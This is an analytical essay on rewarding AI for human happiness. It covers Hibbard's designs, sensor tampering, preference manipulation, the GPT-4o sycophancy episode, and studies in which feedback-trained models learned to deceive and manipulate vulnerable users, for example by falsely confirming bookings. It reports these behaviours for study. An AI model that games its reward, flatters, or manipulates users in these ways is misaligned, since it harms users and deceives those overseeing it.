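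*Magical Categories* adds that rewarding the machine when people agree would only change which signal it is rewarded for faking. It could mass-produce things that it classifies as people saying "Yes, that's happiness!" Learning exactly what people mean by a smile wouldn't be enough either, because a powerful machine could wire human faces into permanent smiles.

### Knowing what happiness is and pursuing it

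Neural networks have improved greatly since 2008, and people still argue about how much this weakens Yudkowsky's case. A current language model would almost certainly output "no" if asked whether a molecular smiley face is a happy person. It learned a usable definition of happiness from examples, much as Hibbard expected, without anyone writing one for it.

One reply is that such a model may have learned what looks like happiness. Suppose people label 100 short video clips correctly except for five, in which they mistake polite smiles for happiness. Training would favour a model that had learned what these people call happiness, because it would match all 100 labels, while a model that had learned to recognise real happiness would match only 95. An AI that maximised the favoured model's output would have a reason to produce convincing appearances of happiness.

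Another reply is that knowing what makes people happy doesn't give a machine the goal of making them happy. A con artist may understand exactly what a lonely widower wants and use it to take his savings. Developers also need to give a machine the right goal while they can still correct it, but it may not understand happiness well until it is too powerful to correct.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that knowledge and values are harder to separate in language models, because the models absorb both from human writing. He also thinks the models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. This may be reassuring about a system that answers questions, but less so about Hibbard's machine, which would have a single quantity to maximise. Heylighen himself accepts that learning agents exploit loopholes in their rewards.

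Deep learning has largely answered the claim that a capable machine would mistake a drawing for a happy person. But maximising a learned score may still be unsafe, because a search for the highest score favours whatever the model scores too highly.

### Computing the reward from a model of the world

An AI that understands happiness perfectly could still interfere with its own sensors. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets a machine rewrite its own observations. If its reward is one of those observations, the machine can set it to the maximum permanently. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, compared this with rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

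Ring and Orseau compare the machine's average reward with and without the box. Let *p* be the machine's confidence that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it could earn without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings at least *p* on average, and leaving it alone brings at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). If *r* is 0.7, using the box brings more reward once *p* passes about 0.77. If the box exists, the machine can become almost certain that it does by exploring.

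Hibbard's remedy is a model-based utility function. The machine learns a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then calculates its reward from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

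In the simplest case, the machine needs to know only whether the nurse is content:

reward = P(content) × reward if content + P(not content) × reward if not content

Suppose the reward is 1 if she is content and 0 if she isn't, and the machine estimates a 40% chance that she is content. It then covers the camera with a photo of her smiling. The camera now shows a smile, but the machine has a record of putting the photo there, so its estimate stays at 40% and its expected reward at 0.4. The estimate doesn't change because the model accounts for the machine's own actions as well as its observations.

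Hibbard demonstrated the idea in two simple examples but did not prove that it works in general. Designers must also use text, images or recordings to describe what the machine should look for in its model before that model exists. The description might match nothing, or it might match the wrong thing, as in the smiley-face problem. Even with an accurate model, the AI could drug the nurse into contentment. The model would then correctly show a contented nurse, and the reward would be 1.

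### Hibbard's admission and his repair

In his September 2012 note, Hibbard accepted that this was the real error in his proposal. A machine rewarded for long-term human life satisfaction would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. The error affected his 2004 and 2008 papers as well as the original column.

Others had already described the general problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. Hutter wrote in 2005 that an advanced AI might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners may alter their surroundings to gain reward, whether or not this achieves what people want. Those surroundings include people. Yudkowsky's example of faces wired into smiles had nearly made the same point.

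In his note, Hibbard called the smiley-face argument "moot" after this admission. That was too quick, because a machine that never alters anyone could still pursue the wrong concept of happiness.

The repair in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses two programs. The first only watches people and builds a model of them, and the second uses the model to choose actions. To rate a possible future, the second program asks a simulated version of each person for a score between 0 and 1 and averages the answers. In the faulty version of this scheme, the simulated person comes from that future, so the AI may already have altered them. Hibbard instead uses a simulation of the person as they are now, who explores the future through sights and sounds and then scores it:

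- faulty score = later life, judged by the person's later values
- repaired score = later life, judged by the person's present values

The AI can no longer raise its score directly by changing the nurse's values, because the score isn't based on her later values. Hibbard also counts only people who exist at the time of the decision, so the AI can't raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please.

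Present values go out of date, however. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run by the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the AI must keep relearning what people value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise warns that a system tied to people's old preferences will become increasingly misaligned. But an AI that serves today's values has a reason to prevent updates to them, because serving different values would be a loss by today's standard.

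Hibbard tries to solve this by having the AI learn from its record. It scores each past action by the values people held just before that action, and learns to predict such scores for new actions. Updating is then part of what it learns to do. He adds a filter to remove actions that worked by changing people:

gap = results judged by later values − the same results judged by earlier values

A positive gap means the results look better to people after their values have changed. Hibbard offers three versions of the filter. The strictest rejects an action if the gap is positive at any later date, the second if the average gap is positive, and the third if the sum of the gaps, with later dates weighted more heavily, is positive. A rejected action gets a score of 0, the lowest possible.

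### A test with two people

Suppose an AI serves only Ruth and Sam and has four options. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a person's score by their earlier values, then by their later values.

| Action | Ruth | Sam | Average | Gap | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Repair their homes | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
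| Give both a drug that makes them easily pleased | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.25 / 1.00 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Teach Ruth to love music | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.60 / 0.75 | +0.15 | 0 |

An AI that maximises later satisfaction chooses the drug, since both people end up at 1.0. Hibbard's repaired AI chooses to mend their homes, so the repair works in the case he designed it for. Judging by earlier values would have been enough, because the drug scores only 0.25 by those values.

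The filter handles the music lessons badly. By Ruth's earlier values they are slightly better than doing nothing, but they also teach her to enjoy music more than she expected. The gap is positive, so the lessons get the same score as the drug. A history course that made Ruth more critical of how her town treats poor people would pass, because her lower satisfaction would make the gap negative. The filter lets an AI teach people to be dissatisfied with their lives but penalises it for teaching them to enjoy their lives more.

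Therapy raises similar difficulties. Suppose Sam is depressed and asks for help. Before treatment, he rates the life he would have after it at 0.7. Once he has recovered, he rates the same life at 0.8. The strictest filter rejects the therapy because his second rating is higher than his first.

The other filters depend on timing. Therapy is often unpleasant at first, so Sam's gaps over three periods might be −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. The strictest filter rejects the therapy because the last gap is positive. The second filter accepts it because the average is negative. If the third filter weights the gaps by 1, 2 and 3, the weighted sum is +0.1, so it rejects the therapy. None of these calculations includes the fact that Sam asked for treatment.

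Moral growth is harder still, because a person's earlier values may be what needs to change. Imagine a man who dislikes foreigners and would rate life in a mixed neighbourhood at 0.3, but at 0.8 after living there for some years. If the AI causes this change, the filter doesn't count the increase, but if his own friendships change his mind, the AI will start using his new values at the next update. An AI built to Hibbard's design can therefore follow this kind of moral progress but has no reason to encourage it. That may be wise for a very powerful AI, but it would leave some people with prejudices they would later be glad to lose.

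A more basic flaw is that the filter compares people's values before and after an action, when it should compare their values with and without it. People adapt to many circumstances even when no AI is involved. If Ruth and Sam gradually come to rate the same lives more highly, the gap is positive even when the AI does nothing, so doing nothing also gets a score of 0.

Asking people as they are now also brings back their forecasting errors. A simulated widow who looked at her future could be too pessimistic about it, as recently widowed people in the German panel were. Hibbard concedes that viewing a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects people overall to recognise catastrophes. That is reasonable, but the nurse's choice between two cities depends on much smaller differences.

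### Decisions when preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem more generally. Standard reinforcement learning scores what happens by one fixed rule. In the paper's model, the rule can depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have.

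In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores being shown them at −100 while he is a sceptic and at +100 once he believes them. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Showing him the theories then totals 0 over two steps (−100 + 100) and +100 over three, so an AI that plans over three steps and maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him. The AI's forecasts are all correct, and Bob approves by the end.

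Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which avoids the flaw in Hibbard's filter. They compare eight possible objectives. The table applies each one to Bob, who starts as a sceptic.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him, given at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
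| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in his first views |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help his values improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
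| Myopic reward | Bob now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Hibbard's original proposal resembles real-time reward, because the machine is rewarded whenever people are satisfied at the time. His wish to give distant years more weight makes the problem worse. Suppose lowering the nurse's expectations reduces her satisfaction by 1 point in the first year and raises it by 0.25 points in each later year. Over five years the AI gains nothing, but over twenty it gains 3.75 points. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that changing a person earns more real-time reward over a long enough period if the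 changed person is easier to satisfy on average.

A short planning horizon is also unsafe. Misleading headlines get clicks today but lose readers' trust later, and an AI that plans only one step ahead will keep using them because the lost trust falls outside its horizon.

Hibbard's fix is closer to initial reward with regular updates. Under initial reward, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps showing him conspiracies, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not solve this, because a believer who is asked for his new preferences may say he wants to stay a believer. Regular updates help only if something other than the AI can change Bob's mind between updates.

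An AI that judges by people's earlier values may still change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life once he had it. By his original values, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Hibbard's filter wouldn't prevent the first push, because the man's later values rate the results lower than his original values do, making the gap negative. The next update would stop the AI from keeping him there, provided he could still go back.

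The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the most careful attempt to permit good influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that every version of a person the AI could bring about must consider its plan at least as good as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing plan is better for one version without being worse for another. Sam's therapy passes if he prefers it both when depressed and when well. But if he could also become someone who despises therapy, it fails, even though he may never become that person. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

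Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. They also show why a better formula may not exist. Suppose all of Bob's numbers stayed the same, but the AI showed him jazz instead of conspiracy theories, and he disliked it at first and then loved it. Most people would object much less to this AI, even though the mathematics is identical. The relevant difference is how the change happens, which the numbers don't include.

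### Telling help from manipulation

Some newer work therefore studies how people's preferences change as well as how satisfied people are. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The AI should learn from someone's later decisions if they reflect better-formed preferences, but it may do better to rely on earlier decisions if the person has merely stopped considering all the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that testing whether an AI satisfies people's preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects their choices from one that has succeeded in shaping what they want.

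An adviser could keep a record of facts that before-and-after ratings miss, such as whether Sam asked for the therapy, whether what the AI told him was true, and whether he could have stopped at any time. Secretly drugging him would fail on these criteria, however satisfied he was afterwards. People would have to check the record, because an AI rewarded for satisfaction could learn to describe its own methods too favorably. The record also gives less guidance when someone knowingly asks to be made easier to please.

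Consent is least useful in education, because most of the people whose values education changes are children. Hibbard proposes that simulated parents or guardians should score the future on behalf of children too young to judge. This is often sensible, and it is roughly what happens now. But if a girl's parents think girls shouldn't study, their simulations would score her future by values that a good education might lead her to reject.

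## What happens when chatbots and feeds are trained on user satisfaction

Companies already train chatbots and social media feeds on what people like. They use ratings, clicks and return visits as the reward because these can be recorded quickly, while the effects on someone's life may take months to appear. Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, and these systems are the nearest existing test of whether an AI rewarded for people's approval leaves them better off. Their failures don't refute his proposal, though, because he wanted a much longer time horizon.

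### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions three days later and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of the update. OpenAI trains its models by scoring sample responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.

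A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make the reward favor a flattering reply over an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

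OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good before its release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the update had been trained to increase.

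OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also didn't report any measurements of users' wellbeing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like Hibbard, who replaced smiles with long-term life satisfaction, OpenAI needs a way to measure its new goal.

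### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for user approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, it replied to users played by a language model, which rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers then trained Llama to make well-rated replies more likely and used the updated model in the next round. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

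| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it, including violence, theft and drug use |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
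| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful replies. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It could identify them from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

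This kind of harm can easily go unnoticed in average scores. If 2% of users each lose three points of life satisfaction, the average falls by only 0.06 points. The harm didn't show up in public tests either. After training with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model scored about the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying and instead discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Such discouragement is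 harder to detect than a false confirmation.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing. A model that explains its replies in caring terms may therefore still have learned to exploit people.

The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful replies would earn approval. The results therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The same behaviours emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Training over up to ten conversational steps was unstable, so it did not make the models clearly more harmful than training over one or two. The experiments do not settle whether planning further ahead increases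 manipulation, as the theory of changeable preferences predicts.

### First impressions and wellbeing a month later

Trials with real users can test whether the chatbots people like at first are good for them. The most informative is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

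| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to +0.05) |
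| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to +0.10) |

The last two rows combine scores from standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. A company that chose between these versions by users' first ratings would pick a warm one, and its users would end up more attached but no healthier.

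The moderately warm version was the most appealing and created the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become warmer over that period. The typical 2025 model was closer to the moderately warm version than to any of the other four. About 23% of the trial's participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would develop this pattern.

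The trial also randomly assigned topics. People who discussed personal and emotional matters found the first conversation more engaging than people who discussed British politics, but after four weeks their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. This may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, while the political group was better off. That comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

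*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week trial in which 1,364 participants discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day. People assigned a flattering chatbot felt better after conversations and found them more helpful than people assigned a neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The trial also had a group that used no AI, but the main results compare the two kinds of chatbot, so they can't show whether using any chatbot is better than using none.

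In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Training on such choices would therefore favour the chatbot that seems to make people's friendships less satisfying.

The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure. People didn't spend less time with others, so their friendships may not have changed. The flattering chatbot may instead have raised the standard by which they judged their friends, and similar changes of scale complicate national happiness surveys. But people are still worse off if the higher standard makes them enjoy their friends' company less.

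### Mixed results from other trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

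By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found in a seven-day study that people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a larger fall in loneliness. The result was exploratory (p = 0.046). Because people again chose how much to write, neither finding can show what would happen if an AI encouraged them to chat more.

Advice can also influence what people do without making them happier. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of personal advice from GPT-4o with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter with the model for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but this didn't improve their wellbeing. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 60% followed its advice even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations,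 and the researchers asked about wellbeing again two weeks after the conversation. Two weeks is long enough to show whether advice to sleep more helps, but not whether someone was right to change careers.

Some chatbots may do better if their designers aim at wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an app built for students' wellbeing, found small improvements in loneliness and belonging compared with a control group. Both results were barely statistically significant, so they need repeating.

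Personal memory may matter less than developers expect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how close they felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. A developer who compares regular users' ratings with new users' could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for a better model.

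None of these trials lasted much longer than a month. People can take years to adapt to a change in their lives, so a month is far too short to test Hibbard's idea of long-term satisfaction.

### Clicks, return visits and social media feeds

Social media companies faced the problem of short-term rewards before chatbot companies did. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how early feeds were designed to increase clicks, views and likes. Companies later tried to measure long-term value, but they mostly measured whether people kept using the service.

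Continued use is a poor measure of wellbeing because people return to things for many reasons. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days with either a companion chatbot or word games. Afterwards, 40 of 65 people in the games group said they had kept playing, while 14 of 65 in the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot. A company that judged by return visits would prefer the games, regardless of which activity had done people more good.

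*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a field study by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts. The political posts it chose were angrier and more hostile, and made users feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers. Since users judged individual posts, the study can't show how months of reading them affected their lives.

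Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured wellbeing directly in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Reported wellbeing rose slightly, and people used Facebook less after the experiment ended. This suggests people's earlier habits were an unreliable guide to what was good for them. But the experiment removed the whole service, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the way Facebook ranked posts.

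### Rating advice after its consequences

Hindsight feedback is an attempt to lengthen the horizon without waiting for real results. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed it in *RLHS* (2025), where the letters stand for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It has four steps:

1. The AI gives a user advice, and the user decides what to do.
2. A language model simulates what happens next.
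3. The user, who may also be simulated, sees this outcome and rates the advice.
4. Training rewards the AI for advice that earns high ratings.

Suppose a shopper needs a laptop with a ten-hour battery, and the AI says a six-hour model will do. The shopper believes this and might immediately rate the answer 5 out of 5. If the shopper sees a simulation of the battery dying on a long journey before rating the answer, the rating might be 1, and training on it would not reward the AI for the false claim.

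Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on hindsight ratings served users substantially better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in evaluations with human participants. They also did better on general tests of truthfulness. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that hindsight can help even when the AI simulates the outcomes with its own model of the world, because the ratings no longer depend on expectations the AI has inflated.

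A simulation can reveal only consequences that the simulator can predict. The simulator can find a laptop's battery life in its specifications, but it has no comparable source for how lonely the nurse would be in a new city. If it overestimates how long people enjoy a pay rise, training on hindsight ratings will reward the AI for recommending better-paid jobs far from home. The simulations come from language models, which have already made large errors in predicting how interventions affect people.

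Hindsight also doesn't solve the problem of an AI that changes its users. A user the AI has talked into a conspiracy theory may look back and approve. The method is therefore promising against false product claims, but much less so against gradual changes in what people want.

Following up with real people would test both the advice and the simulator. Denton and colleagues argue that developers should use evidence gathered over days, months and years, and balance it against what users want now. They base this argument on earlier research and don't test a training method. They acknowledge that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to one feature of a chatbot, and that overriding people's present wishes for their own good may be paternalistic.

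Randomly assigning users to different versions would solve much of the first problem. A company would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing. That is easy for a service with millions of users, but waiting for the results is harder. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks, so it would have updated the model several times before a one-year trial produced results.

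## Whether happiness is the right goal for an AI

Suppose an AI could perfectly forecast how happy every action would make everyone, and never tampered with people or their answers. Somebody would still have to decide whether it should maximise happiness. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. What matters about an outcome is how well people's lives go for them, and a life goes well to the extent that it is happy.
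2. People's reports of their happiness or life satisfaction track this closely enough.
3. An AI should therefore choose whatever raises reported happiness most.

### The case for maximising happiness

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, they think winning a Nobel Prize can improve someone's life only by changing how the winner feels. This view gives a simple account of what friendship, health and success have in common. It is also hard to see how something could harm a person who never feels its effects.

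Some economists have more practical reasons for counting happiness. They measure benefits in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a gain of one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a counselling service raises 200 people's ratings by half a point for two years, it produces 200 WELLBYs. In 2021 the British Treasury valued a WELLBY at about £13,000, which lets officials compare counselling with a new road. WELLBYs give a point of satisfaction the same weight whatever a person's income, whereas the usual method, estimating what people would pay for each project, gives rich people more influence because they can afford to pay more.

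These are good reasons to give happiness a lot of weight. But an official who has counted the WELLBYs can still reject a project because it breaks a promise or treats someone unfairly. An AI that only maximises happiness would reject the project only if the broken promise or unfair treatment made people less happy overall.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. A man who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain, unaware of the tank and believing he is writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs him outside. If only experiences matter, he should plug in for life. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and concluded that things other than experiences matter to them.

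Nozick suggested three reasons for refusing the tank. People want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and a man who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would really bring about whatever its user could have achieved. He found such devices disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". The result machine is closer to Hibbard's AI than the tank is. If an AI arranged the nurse's promotion and chose her friends, her job and friendships would be real, but she would have achieved much less herself.

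In 1989 Nozick added the case of someone whose happiness depends on deceptions they will never discover. Critics only pretend to admire their work, their partner is unfaithful, and their children secretly detest them. Few parents would want this life for their children, but it would score highly on a perfect forecast of life satisfaction.

#### Testing people's answers

Most people refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original story to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break. Others may have shown status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are.

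Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 50% when told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they would be in a maximum-security prison. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard also suggests that people may refuse to plug in because they dislike risk.

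The prison result, which came from only 24 people, shows little because someone can value reality and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. The other two results are better evidence of status quo bias, but people who leave the machine also lose everyone they know. Some of the people who stayed may have cared more about those relationships than about keeping things as they were.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that this neither refutes nor supports the view that only experiences matter.

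*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports a similar survey in which Boris's two possible lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland's reasonable defence is that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. But Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who is 99% sure that only happiness matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The survey therefore shows that people give reality some value, but not how much.

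The two surveys suggest that most people value both happiness and reality and would trade one for the other. Over half chose the machine when it offered a much more enjoyable life, and fewer than a tenth did when it didn't. The comparison is rough because Weijers surveyed students and Rowland surveyed online workers. Similarly, when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better but doesn't change what they perceive, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, which suggests that people mind artificial happiness less when they keep their real lives.

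A hedonist can reply that the majority may be wrong about what is good for them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suggest that people prefer the real life because it does some good for others. That is a moral reason for choosing the real life, and doesn't show that it is better for the person living it. These replies are a fair defence of hedonism as a theory of wellbeing, but they give less support to building an AI that maximises happiness. If truth or achievement matters for moral reasons, an AI that ignores it still leaves out something important, unless truth or achievement matters only because it makes other people happy.

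In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered a related objection, that his machine would permanently switch on everyone's pleasure centres. He said that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, so the machine wouldn't either. That may rule out the tank, but Nozick's deceived person has a job, a family and apparent admirers, and would look satisfied to almost anyone. In *What is This Thing Called Love?*, a presentation of his 2001 design, Hibbard also wanted machines to "leave us alone when we want". A machine that valued only happiness would leave people alone only when that made them happier. If it should leave them alone in other cases too, it needs a second value.

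### People who have learned to expect little

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have very little often learn to be content with it. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to put up with poor health and not to see it as a reason for complaint.

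The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had shown little anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then became much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An AI that maximised satisfaction over the next year would have had a reason to cancel the programme.

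Such an AI could also spend money in the wrong places. Suppose a clinic would raise satisfaction from 6.0 to 6.2 in a village where people are used to being ill, and a park would raise it from 7.0 to 7.3 in a comfortable suburb of the same size. If the two cost the same, the AI funds the park. Its forecasts are correct, but the villagers go without a clinic because they are so used to illness that treating it raises their satisfaction less.

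If the villagers feel worse than they say, a better measure of feelings might solve the problem. If they really are content, a better measure won't help, and anyone who still thinks the clinic should come first must believe that health matters beyond its effect on happiness.

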